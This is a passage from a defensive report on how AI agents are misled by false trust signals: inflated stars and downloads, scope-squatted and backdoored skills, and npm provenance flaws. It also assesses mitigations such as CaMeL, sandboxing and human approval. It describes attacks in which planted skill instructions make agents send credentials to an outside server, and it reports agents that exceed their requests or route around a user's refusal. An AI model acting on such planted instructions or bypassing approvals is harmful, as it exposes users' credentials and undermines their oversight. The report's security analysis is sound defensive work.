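The researchers couldn't confirm that any particular star was fake without private data such as network addresses, so they checked how many of the suspected repositories had since disappeared from GitHub. By January 2025, about 90% were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Their detection method also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

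Suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they went to relatively few repositories. In July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign, so an agent picking at random among them would have chosen a suspect one about one time in six.

Not all of the repositories were malicious. Some of those that survived belonged to AI startups or cryptocurrency projects that apparently wanted to look popular. The deleted ones often had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most hid malware.

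Bought stars attracted genuine attention for less than two months, which makes them a poor investment for a startup. But 84% of the repositories were active for under ten days, so the effect lasted long enough for a short malware campaign.

Packages in registries such as PyPI and npm linked to only 229 of the repositories. There were 738 such packages, and no other package in the registry depended on about 70% of them. An agent that checked for dependents as well as stars would have had reason to doubt most of them, though a legitimate new package has no dependents either.

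On ClawHub, the registry of skills for the OpenClaw assistant, one person could inflate a skill's download count within minutes, even though download counts ought to be more reliable than star counts because the registry keeps them. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill with a deliberately harmless back door and pushed its count above 4,000. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* reports that the skill reached the top of the download chart. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

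By March, ClawHub had limits on repeat downloads, but the security company Silverfort found it could raise the download count without triggering the limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers published a skill for Microsoft Outlook and requested more than 20,000 downloads, which put the skill first in its category. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, each time sending Silverfort the user's name and the machine's network name. The number of users was probably much lower, because one installation can account for many runs. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort reporting it.

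Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked the planted skill and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score partly from downloads, so the inflated count both moved the skill up the search results and gave the agent its reason for choosing it. The false evidence here came from the registry itself, rather than from planted web pages as in SearchGEO's skill tests. Silverfort describes only one such request and doesn't say how many of the skill's runs began with an agent's choice rather than a person's.

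### Who published it

A publisher's name is stronger evidence than a download count if the registry controls who can use the name. On npm, a package name can start with a scope, which is a prefix that belongs to one user or organization. An agent that knows a vendor's scope can therefore reject a package that someone else published under a similar name.

ClawHub's scoped plugin names looked like npm's, but the registry didn't check that publishers owned the scopes they used. ThreatCluster's *23 ClawHub Plugins Exploit Scope Squatting Vulnerability* reports that researchers found 23 plugins from outsiders under @openclaw and @clawhub, the official scopes of the assistant and the registry. Underhill (2026) also covered the case in June, in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. The plugins' names implied a false affiliation, but that doesn't establish that they contained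 malware. An agent that had learned from npm to trust scopes would still have wrongly concluded that the plugins were official.

Official names also change. OpenClaw was originally called Clawdbot, and O'Reilly told The Stack that within hours of the project giving up that name, attackers took its old handles and began impersonating it. A model trained on data from before the change might look for the project under its old name, which the impersonators now hold.

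Even a correctly identified publisher can change what it publishes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity found on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but after they had gained a following, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials and send them to an outside server.

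One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. There may be fewer victims than installs, because one user can install several skills or the same skill several times, and some installs presumably came before the malicious update. Zenity couldn't say how many people lost credentials.

The early installs may well have been genuine, since a copy of a useful skill is also useful. An agent that read one of these skills in its first weeks would have been right to call it harmless, but the next update would have made that judgment wrong. Comparing the skill's publisher with the original's would have revealed the copy from the start, but only to an agent that knew there was an original.

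Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users who had already installed them had to delete their own copies. Zenity also found hundreds of empty listings that it believes attackers were holding for later use. If so, some future malicious skills will have old registration dates.

### What registry scans catch

Registries can also examine uploaded files. ClawHub began screening skills after several groups found malware there in early 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports 386 malicious skills. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, and its reviewers confirmed that 76 (1.9%) contained malicious instructions to agents. Eight of those were still available when Snyk published its results.

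ClawHub responded by adding two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and blocking downloads of skills they flagged. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that remained unblocked between February and May 2026. Two of them installed programs that steal data from Macs, and another was too large for the scanners to examine properly. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

Uploads planted by researchers test screening more directly. O'Reilly's skill went online in January, before ClawHub added the scanners. Silverfort's came later, probably after the scanners were added, and ClawHub didn't identify it as malicious. Silverfort had presented the data collection as ordinary usage reporting, and plenty of legitimate software reports such details, so a scanner could reasonably have let it through. Two deliberately mild uploads are too few to estimate how often scanning fails.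 Both were also skills, and registries of tool servers may screen uploads differently.

The assurance an agent can take from a clean scan depends on the share of malicious uploads the scanner misses. Suppose 1.9% of skills are malicious, as in Snyk's sample, and the scanner never flags a harmless one. If it catches 90% of the malicious skills, a clean result lowers the risk to about 0.2%. If it catches half, the risk falls only to about 1%. Unit 42's five skills don't show which case is closer to the truth, because calculating a miss rate also requires knowing how many malicious skills the scanners caught.

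The number of malicious skills seems to be growing. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills from public repositories. In the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. Some of this growth may reflect a larger supply of skills or better detection. The skills ESET blocked are about 0.3% of those it examined, well below the share Snyk found on ClawHub, but the two companies looked at different collections and may not define "malicious" the same way.

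O'Reilly argues that scanning files can't show whether a skill is safe, because its effects depend on how a model interprets the instructions. This is partly right, but Snyk found its 76 cases in the skills' written instructions, so reading the files catches some attackers. Reading them works less well when the instructions look reasonable until an agent combines them with a particular task.

The timing of a scan also matters. Zenity's copies would have passed a scan on the day they first appeared. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), npm maintainers who use staged publishing can now approve a new version only after its malware scan has finished, so nobody can install it before then. Scanners that run suspicious code are also at risk themselves, as the security company in the Anthropic incident found.

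### After a malicious skill is installed

If a malicious skill gets past these checks, the agent's own software may still stop it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 open-source agents did this in September 2026.

Their tool, TrustProbe, analyzes an agent's source code for routes from a skill's text to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file. It found 1,566 possible routes. For each one, a language model wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker. The researchers then ran the agent and checked whether the marker reached the sensitive operation by the expected route. They counted a flaw only if the marker did so and they also confirmed a harmful effect, such as a change to a test file.

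They found 104 flaws, including at least one in every agent and 24 in OpenClaw. Forty-nine let a skill run commands chosen by its author, 27 exposed files, 22 changed files, five caused network requests and one allowed code injection. Each flaw counted is a route through the software, so one repair might close several.

The agents ran with permissive settings in the main test. The researchers then tried the strictest approval settings that could work without a person present. Eight agents had such settings, which were relevant to 89 of the flaws. Of those 89, 31 still worked. In some cases, the agent reached the operation by a route that bypassed the approval rules. In others, the rules didn't cover the operation.

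Installing a skill seems to give its text extra influence. When the researchers sent the same text to the agents as an ordinary message, only 33 of the 104 flaws worked. One reason is that OpenClaw instructs the model to read and follow any installed skill that matches the task. OpenClaw also has a setting that lets programs bundled with a skill run without the user's approval. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because all 104 had by definition worked at least once and agents don't behave identically on every run.

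Wang and colleagues also ran 633 real skills from public registries and official repositories. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25%), the skill's content passed through one of the vulnerable routes. These skills were not necessarily malicious, since a legitimate skill that runs commands also has to send them to the shell. With small edits, the researchers turned 15 of these skills into working attacks, which they kept off the public registries.

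All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A more cautious model might refuse some of the instructions, but changing the model wouldn't fix the gaps in the approval rules, because those are in the agents' software.

### How trusted publishing works

Provenance is stronger evidence than popularity or an account name because it connects a package to particular source code. On npm, it usually comes from a system called trusted publishing.

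Many projects use an automated service, such as GitHub Actions, to build and publish their releases. The service used to need a long-lived npm token, which works like a password, so anyone who stole it could publish new versions. Trusted publishing replaces the token with a temporary credential for each job, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) explains.

The maintainer first tells npm which repository may publish the package and which workflow file (the script that builds and releases the package) it must use. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes this as a policy that ties the package to an approved source. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow. If the token matches the maintainer's settings, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

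npm also creates a provenance attestation automatically. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), the attestation gives users cryptographic proof of where and how the package was built. It doesn't include a judgment of the code. If the repository contains malware, the attestation will accurately name the repository that the malware came from.

The system does stop some attacks. Once a project's long-lived tokens are gone, attackers can't steal them. If a project still has an old token and an attacker uses it to publish from their own computer, the release will lack the attestation that earlier releases had. An attestation can also expose a copied package, because the copy's source is in a different repository from the original's.

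Someone has to read the attestation to notice these differences, and the AI coding assistants in the experiment described earlier rarely did.

### The abandoned repository names

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm identified approved repositories. Every GitHub repository has a permanent number and a name made up of its owner and title. GitHub included both in its tokens, but npm initially checked only the name. If a maintainer approved a repository and later renamed, moved or deleted it, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and publish new versions of the package.

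This is another case of residual trust, attached to a repository name instead of a domain. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that a package was exposed only if nobody had published a version from the approved repository. After the first such release, npm relied on the permanent number. The exposed packages presumably belonged to maintainers who had set up trusted publishing but kept releasing by other means or stopped releasing.

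Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that together they had more than a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. GitHub stops others from reusing the names of some heavily copied repositories after their owners leave, but Bloom says it counted only names that a stranger could claim.

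These packages were exposed but not necessarily hijacked. Bloom carried out the full attack only on a package and repositories that its researchers controlled, and it doesn't know whether anyone else used the flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That shows that agents try to install such packages, but not that this one contained malware.

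Bloom, a security company, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, excluding dependencies. Bloom has an interest in making the problem look large, but its figures come from monitoring at dozens of organizations. At that rate, few people would review each installation.

Zorz warns that a hijacked package could run a script automatically on every machine that installed it. Since npm 12, such a script runs automatically only if someone has approved the package's scripts or the machine has an older version of npm.

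Bloom reported the flaw on June 6. GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. A stranger who claims the name years later can therefore no longer use a forgotten arrangement. GitHub didn't tell Zorz whether it had also updated arrangements already used for a release, but according to The Hacker News, those were never exposed.

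A release that exploited this flaw would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, which by then had the maintainer's old name. An agent that compared that name with the one in the package's old documentation could have found an exact match.

### Malware with valid provenance

Attackers have published malware with genuine attestations in other ways. On June 1, 2026, attackers published a credential-stealing worm in new versions of more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services group. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), an analysis for the security company BoostSecurity, explains why npm accepted these versions. The attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to add a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches, separate working copies of the code within the same repository.

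Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attackers left it alone and published from temporary branches. npm accepted their counterfeit workflow because it checked the repository and the workflow's file name, not the branch. The attestations were accurate and recorded the temporary branches. An agent that checked only for valid provenance would have accepted the worm, but it would have had good reason to stop if it had also compared the branch with those of earlier releases.

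In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance. The security company CloudSEK linked the package to a campaign called GHAPPIER.

An attestation reveals different things depending on how the attacker publishes:

| How the attacker publishes | Attestation on the release | What could reveal the attack |
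|---|---|---|
| With a stolen long-lived token, from their own computer | None | Earlier releases had an attestation |
| As a copy under a similar name | Can be valid | It names the copy's repository, not the original's |
| From an abandoned repository name, before GitHub's fix | Valid | The repository is new, although its name is familiar |
| Through a maintainer's account, from a temporary branch | Valid | Releases don't normally come from that branch |
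| Through a maintainer's account, by the project's usual process | Valid | Nothing in the attestation |

The last row is the hardest case, and it covers more than stolen accounts. The security expert Jeff Williams told ReversingLabs that npm's measures can't deal with malicious insiders or compromised maintainers. Karlo Zanki, a reverse engineer at ReversingLabs, pointed out that shorter-lived tokens wouldn't have stopped Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, because the worm published infected packages immediately.

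Attackers have most to gain from compromising packages that are already popular. In March 2026, someone put malware into axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. Xygeni's *npm Package Security* attributes the malware to a nation-state. An agent that installed an infected version would have chosen a real package, spelled its name correctly and seen an accurate download count. Checks for lookalikes, invented names and inflated popularity would not have helped, because they only test whether the agent has found the right package.

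A popular package with millions of users is less likely to have begun as malware, but a single bad version can reach far more victims, so attackers will spend more effort on its maintainers. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, by a maintainer of the JavaScript platform Node.js, describes one such effort. A stranger with a professional manner urged the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted the maintainers of several other widely used packages, including Lodash and dotenv.

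Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code for two-factor login, according to GitHub. This gives the real owner time to notice a takeover and makes it harder to exploit an expired email domain, at least for the most important packages.

If Red Hat's packages had used staged publishing, the counterfeit workflow could still have submitted the worm, but a maintainer would have had to approve each release with two-factor authentication. An attacker who also controlled that maintainer's npm login and second factor could have approved the releases, and the approval step would have added little protection if the maintainer didn't examine releases before approving them.

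## Designing trust boundaries for agents

Staged publishing requires a person to approve each release because no registry signal can establish whether the release is safe. Anyone who sets up an agent must similarly decide whether each signal the agent reads can influence what it looks at or give it permission to act.

### Evidence and permission

Suppose an agent uses search rank to pick five libraries to compare. If an attacker has poisoned the results, the agent wastes time on a bad candidate. If the agent instead installs whatever ranks first, the same poisoned result runs the attacker's code. The ranking is equally reliable in both cases, but the mistake costs much more in the second:

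expected loss = chance that the signal is wrong × damage the agent can do before another check

Better signals lower an agent's average chance of error, but attackers look for cases where a signal fails and steer agents toward them. An agent under attack may therefore be almost certain to make a mistake. For this reason, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a 99% success rate is a failing grade.

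The damage an agent can do is easier to control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging each agent by the most serious action it can complete before another independent decision. An agent that can draft a payment but not send it can do less damage than one that can do both, however well either judges invoices.

In several of the failures described earlier, a signal was enough to permit an action. Agentforce could send customer data to a lapsed domain because the domain was on its allowlist. Clerk's website was genuine, and that was enough for an agent to run a command that could fetch a stranger's package. Each signal was accurate about what it attested, so better detection of fakes wouldn't have helped. Limiting the agents' actions would still have worked. If Agentforce had been unable to send customer records outside the company, it wouldn't have mattered who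 owned the domain.

OpenAI's guide adds that an action can follow every rule and still be unauthorized. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The vendor is approved and the price is within the agent's limit, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. Elsewhere, OpenAI compares agents to customer service staff. Some customers will deceive them, but their employer's software limits how much they can refund, however convincing the customer's story is.

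### OpenAI's link check

The link check that OpenAI described in January 2026 uses an outside signal to grant permission, but only for one narrow purpose. When an agent opens a web address, the site's owner sees the whole address, including anything the agent added. An attacker can therefore use a prompt injection to make the agent add private data to an address and open that address.

A site's reputation is little help in judging whether a URL contains someone's data. As described earlier, the agent instead opens a URL automatically only if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web. The match must be exact, because checking only the domain would allow URLs with any data added to the end.

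If the address doesn't match, the agent looks for another page or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. A failed match doesn't mean the site is malicious, since a page published this morning or a private link the user needs could also fail.

OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The check doesn't establish that the page is truthful or harmless, so the impostor's documentation in the sign-in example would pass as soon as the crawler had recorded it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's post, calls the check a significant improvement but says some leakage remains possible.

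The crawler needs to be independent because an attacker could otherwise supply the addresses. Anthropic's Claude app had a similar rule, but it also accepted links from pages Claude had already fetched. Willison reports that Anthropic removed this exception after a researcher used it to extract personal details.

### Connections and credentials

Limits on outgoing connections apply the same idea to everything an agent runs. The network or operating system keeps a list of permitted destinations and blocks connections to all others. This works against hijacked agents and malicious packages, as long as they can't edit the list.

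These limits require upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a restricted environment, safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The limits also miss leaks through permitted destinations. Willison describes cases involving Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Google's Antigravity and the email program Superhuman, in which researchers found that an attacker could receive data through a permitted service. None of these cases involved a lapsed domain, as ForcedLeak did. Before adding a destination, someone needs to check whether strangers can collect data there, which a reputation score doesn't show.

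Isolated installation protects what the list of destinations doesn't, by running the package manager and the new code in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or keys. *Dependency cooldowns* describes an attack on npm users in which the malicious versions were online for only four to five hours but stole credentials from thousands of developers, including keys for remote machines and GitHub accounts. They would have had little to steal if they had been installed in a container without credentials.

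Some tasks need credentials, such as downloading a company's private packages. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to a single task and resource. Willison suggests that any key a coding agent can see should belong to a test account with a strict spending limit. Isolation doesn't help once the developer copies the code out of the container and deploys it.

### Pinned versions and release delays

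A project pinned to a good version of one of Red Hat's packages would not have installed the worm until someone chose to update. But the project doesn't get security fixes until then either, so someone has to keep reviewing updates. Pinning also doesn't protect a first installation. In the sign-in job, there is no earlier version to return to, and the agent would pin the impostor's package just as it would the real one.

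Pinning versions doesn't limit an agent that can edit the list of pinned versions, so OpenAI's guide places a second limit in the repository. In its example, a coding agent fixing a bug reads instructions to install an unapproved dependency and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, so the agent can still propose a bad fix but can't merge it.

With a release delay, the package manager ignores versions published in the last few days. AWS reviewed recent attacks through npm and PyPI and found that a one-day wait would have avoided all of them. Datadog Security Labs concludes that a one-day wait would also have avoided the compromised axios versions, though it prefers a week. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) also supports a delay, arguing that most developers have little reason to use such a new dependency.

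These reviews probably overstate how well a delay works, because they can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. A delay wouldn't have stopped the copied skills on skills.sh if users had installed them while they were harmless and updated after the delay had passed. A delay also relies on someone examining the release in the meantime. If every user waited, detection would depend on security researchers and automated scanners.

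Delaying new package versions also delays security fixes, unless the project makes exceptions. According to Willison, pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own tool, added delays in September 2025 with exemptions for chosen packages, and npm followed in February 2026. An attacker who takes over an exempt package can skip the wait. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the update service Renovate went further and added a three-day delay for npm packages to its recommended settings.

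### Ownership and independent sources

Salesforce began its response to ForcedLeak by auditing its allowlist, but an audit only helps until the registration of another listed domain lapses. Regular checks can catch expired domains and suspiciously recent registrations, though they won't catch every domain sold at auction.

OpenAI's advice to prefer temporary permissions to permanent ones suggests a safer way to manage allowlists. Each entry could expire unless a named employee confirms that the company still uses the domain and knows who controls it. Some useful entries would lapse by mistake, but a broken connection is easier to notice than an allowlisted domain that belongs to a stranger.

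Requiring several sources to agree helps only if one attacker can't supply them all, as the calculations on correlated signals showed. Bi and colleagues found that agents that had already accepted a false claim rarely rejected it after checking. Having separate software compare the sources before the agent accepts a claim may therefore work better than reminding the agent to verify it.

Adding more checkers isn't enough if they all examine material an attacker can influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, comparing what one model saw with the page's underlying code and with a second model's opinion. Attacks still got through because a malicious advertisement could influence both what appeared on the screen and the code.

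To check a software package, a team could consult its own list of approved libraries, the documentation of a framework it already uses and the registry's record of the publisher. Different parties control these sources, so an attacker would have to corrupt each one separately. A legitimate new library may appear in none of them and be passed over. These sources also don't help when the genuine package is compromised, as happened with axios.

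### Human approval

A person can stop an action that every automated check has passed, but people's attention is limited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced a routine request with a dangerous command partway through each session. Testers caught the command 13.6% of the time overall, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated reviewer caught it 89% of the time. However, Anthropic sells that reviewer, and paid testers may take less care than people protecting their own machines.

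The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that the reviewer missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned at the time that the reviewer was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions another test, AmPermBench, in which automated systems missed some excessive actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

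Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, often because it showed a command without its effects. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorizes everything in the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the facts a person needs to judge it, such as when a harmless-looking step completes a harmful series.

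Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. They had seen agents do more than asked without breaking any permission rule. When a user refuses an agent's request, the agent is designed to look for another way to finish the job, so a refusal has little effect unless it is technically enforced.

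Companies could ask users for approval less often and explain each request better. OpenAI advises showing reviewers an action's proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of just a familiar service's name. Sandboxing reduces the number of requests, because commands that can't do much harm don't need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

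Another option is to ask the user to vouch for information instead of approving actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email containing ten tasks. A user could approve each task separately, or vouch for the email once and let the agent do all ten. Vouching for the email takes one decision instead of ten, but if that decision is wrong, the agent carries out all ten tasks.

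### Separating content from authority

Some recent designs try to prevent outside content from controlling an agent's actions, even if the model treats that content as trustworthy. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it has to be supervised by a person or checked in another reliable way.

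A research agent can browse freely under this rule if its browser isn't logged in to anything. It can later gain access to internal files if it first permanently loses its outside connection. Meta aims the rule at the worst results of prompt injection and says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. An agent could therefore follow the rule and still recommend the impostor's library. Meta gives worked examples but no test results.

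CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads web pages and emails but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from outside and can apply rules before each action. A malicious page can change a value, such as the text of a summary, but can't add a step to the program.

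In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates to others and found that text from outside could become a trusted instruction when one agent passed it to the next. Their extension sends such text through a separate channel. *SPA* (2026) and *APPA* (2026) tested related designs that track where data came from.

| Design | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
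|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.2% | Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average |
| CaMeL extended across agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.0% | A further fall of 3.2 points |
| *SPA* | 0.4% | 0% in 949 runs | Completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% |
| *APPA* | Not directly comparable | None in 1,320 runs | 64.2% to 91% completed |

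Two old models account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. In *SPA*, the strict rules prevented just four successful attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. These figures alone would make the designs hard to justify for a current model, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a structural guarantee is most valuable against attacks that no benchmark includes. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large test.

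The drop in task success also seems to shrink as models improve. With CaMeL, it was 13.4 points for the two strongest models instead of 21.6. Kolluri and colleagues add that the usual comparison is unfair because it treats the unprotected agent as needing no supervision, when in practice a person has to approve its risky actions. Their design, which tells the agent about the rules so that it can take them into account when planning, cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

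Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie notices, missing buttons and other surprises. The system completed 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection when given one attempt per task, and 57% when given five.

The planner's instructions were safe from outside changes, but false information could still determine which prepared branch the agent followed. The sign-in job has the same problem, because the user's request doesn't name a library and the name must come from the web. Under *SPA*'s strict rules, about 53% of tasks stopped partway, typically because the software blocked outside data from reaching a sensitive tool. It would also block an install command unless a person vouched for the library's name.

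Chrome limits which sites its agent can access. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that selects the sites relevant to the task without ever receiving web content. The agent has read-only access to some of these sites and can click or type on others. A separate model can veto any proposed action based on a description of it, without access to the page. Addresses that the agent writes itself must be known public ones, much as in OpenAI's check. The agent asks the user before it visits a banking site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase.

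Google launched a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers with agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's pages, but in several of the seven, a successful prompt injection could get past this barrier. They carried out a full data theft on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same theft if an injection succeeded. The companies may have changed their products since.

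Even the complete Chrome design would let an agent act on a fake shop, because the shop would be relevant to a shopping task. The design would limit the damage to that shop and leave the final payment to the user.

### The case for relying on outside signals

An agent can't itself examine every page and package. Reading a library's code takes far longer than checking its publisher, and the library may depend on dozens of others. Search engines, registries and security companies can also detect patterns that a single agent can't, such as one account publishing hundreds of lookalike packages.

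Strict rules create risks too. According to OpenAI, a rigid list of trusted sites can produce frequent false alarms. Its enterprise guide says awkward controls push employees toward tools with fewer safeguards. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only constant permission prompts or an AI reviewer that users barely control. Refusals can also make a model look safe when it is simply unhelpful. One model in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* looked safe because it refused, but it didn't help with genuine skills either.

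An article in The Economist argued that AI engineers should work as Victorian bridge builders did, adding redundancy to allow for unreliable iron. Willison objects that attackers, unlike iron, search for the weakest joint. The bridge builders' approach suits decisions where a mistake, such as a bad search result, wastes a few minutes of the user's time. Some errors are tolerable there, and outside signals are well worth using. Willison's objection applies when a mistake could hand over a company's keys, because whether an attacker can cause the error on purpose then matters more than the average error rate.

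### What only the issuers can fix

Registries can correct a false signal for everyone, while agent developers can only limit its effects on their own agents. Semgrep notes that PyPI and npm can withdraw a malicious version and stop further downloads everywhere. Registries can also reserve names that models often invent, and they control how users recover accounts after losing a password. GitHub's fix for abandoned repository names protected every affected package, including those whose maintainers had forgotten the setting.

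Certificate authorities decide how carefully to verify control of a domain and how long a certificate lasts. No agent could have fixed the .mobi lookup, because the agent would have seen only a valid certificate. Search companies can remove a poisoned page for all users. They can also look for sites controlled by the same party, which an agent usually can't detect.

These companies don't always accept this responsibility. As an earlier section described, GitHub treated it as expected behavior when someone registers a wrong name that agents produce. Even a perfectly run registry could only guarantee that its own records were accurate, and those records wouldn't show which library the developer had in mind.

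### The sign-in job again

Suppose the developer from the first section repeats the request, and this time every signal misleads the agent. The impostor's page ranks first, is on an old domain that the attacker bought, and has a valid certificate. The package has inflated download counts, planted favorable reviews and a genuine provenance attestation for the attacker's own repository. The package has been public for a month, so it passes the release delay.

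The developer has set up the agent beforehand to do its research in one session and its coding in another, with only the package's name passing between them.

| Step | Limit that still holds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The session has no credentials or project files, and automatically opens only addresses already known to be public | The agent recommends the wrong library |
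| Installation | A person must approve any new dependency | The developer sees the same false evidence and approves |
| First run | The container has no keys, a copy of the project and invented users, and can connect only to a download-only copy of the registry | The malicious code reads and alters the copy, and may falsify the test results |
| Delivery | The agent can propose a change but not merge it | The proposal contains a malicious library, and perhaps other altered files |

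If the code can't escape the container, the attacker gets no keys or real passwords, and the immediate losses are the developer's time, a spoiled copy of the project and a false report that sign-in works. In the original version of the job, the same code would have run with the developer's own permissions a few minutes after the search.

The worst outcome is still possible if a reviewer merges the change. The library would then handle real users' passwords on the company's servers, which need credentials and outside connections. Pinning would deliver the same malicious files to each server. The reviewer might miss the malicious code, because a proposal to add a library usually shows its name, version and hash but not its code. For software that handles passwords, someone would need to read the library before it goes live or confirm its name with a source outside the agent's search, such as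 the maintainers of a framework the team already uses.
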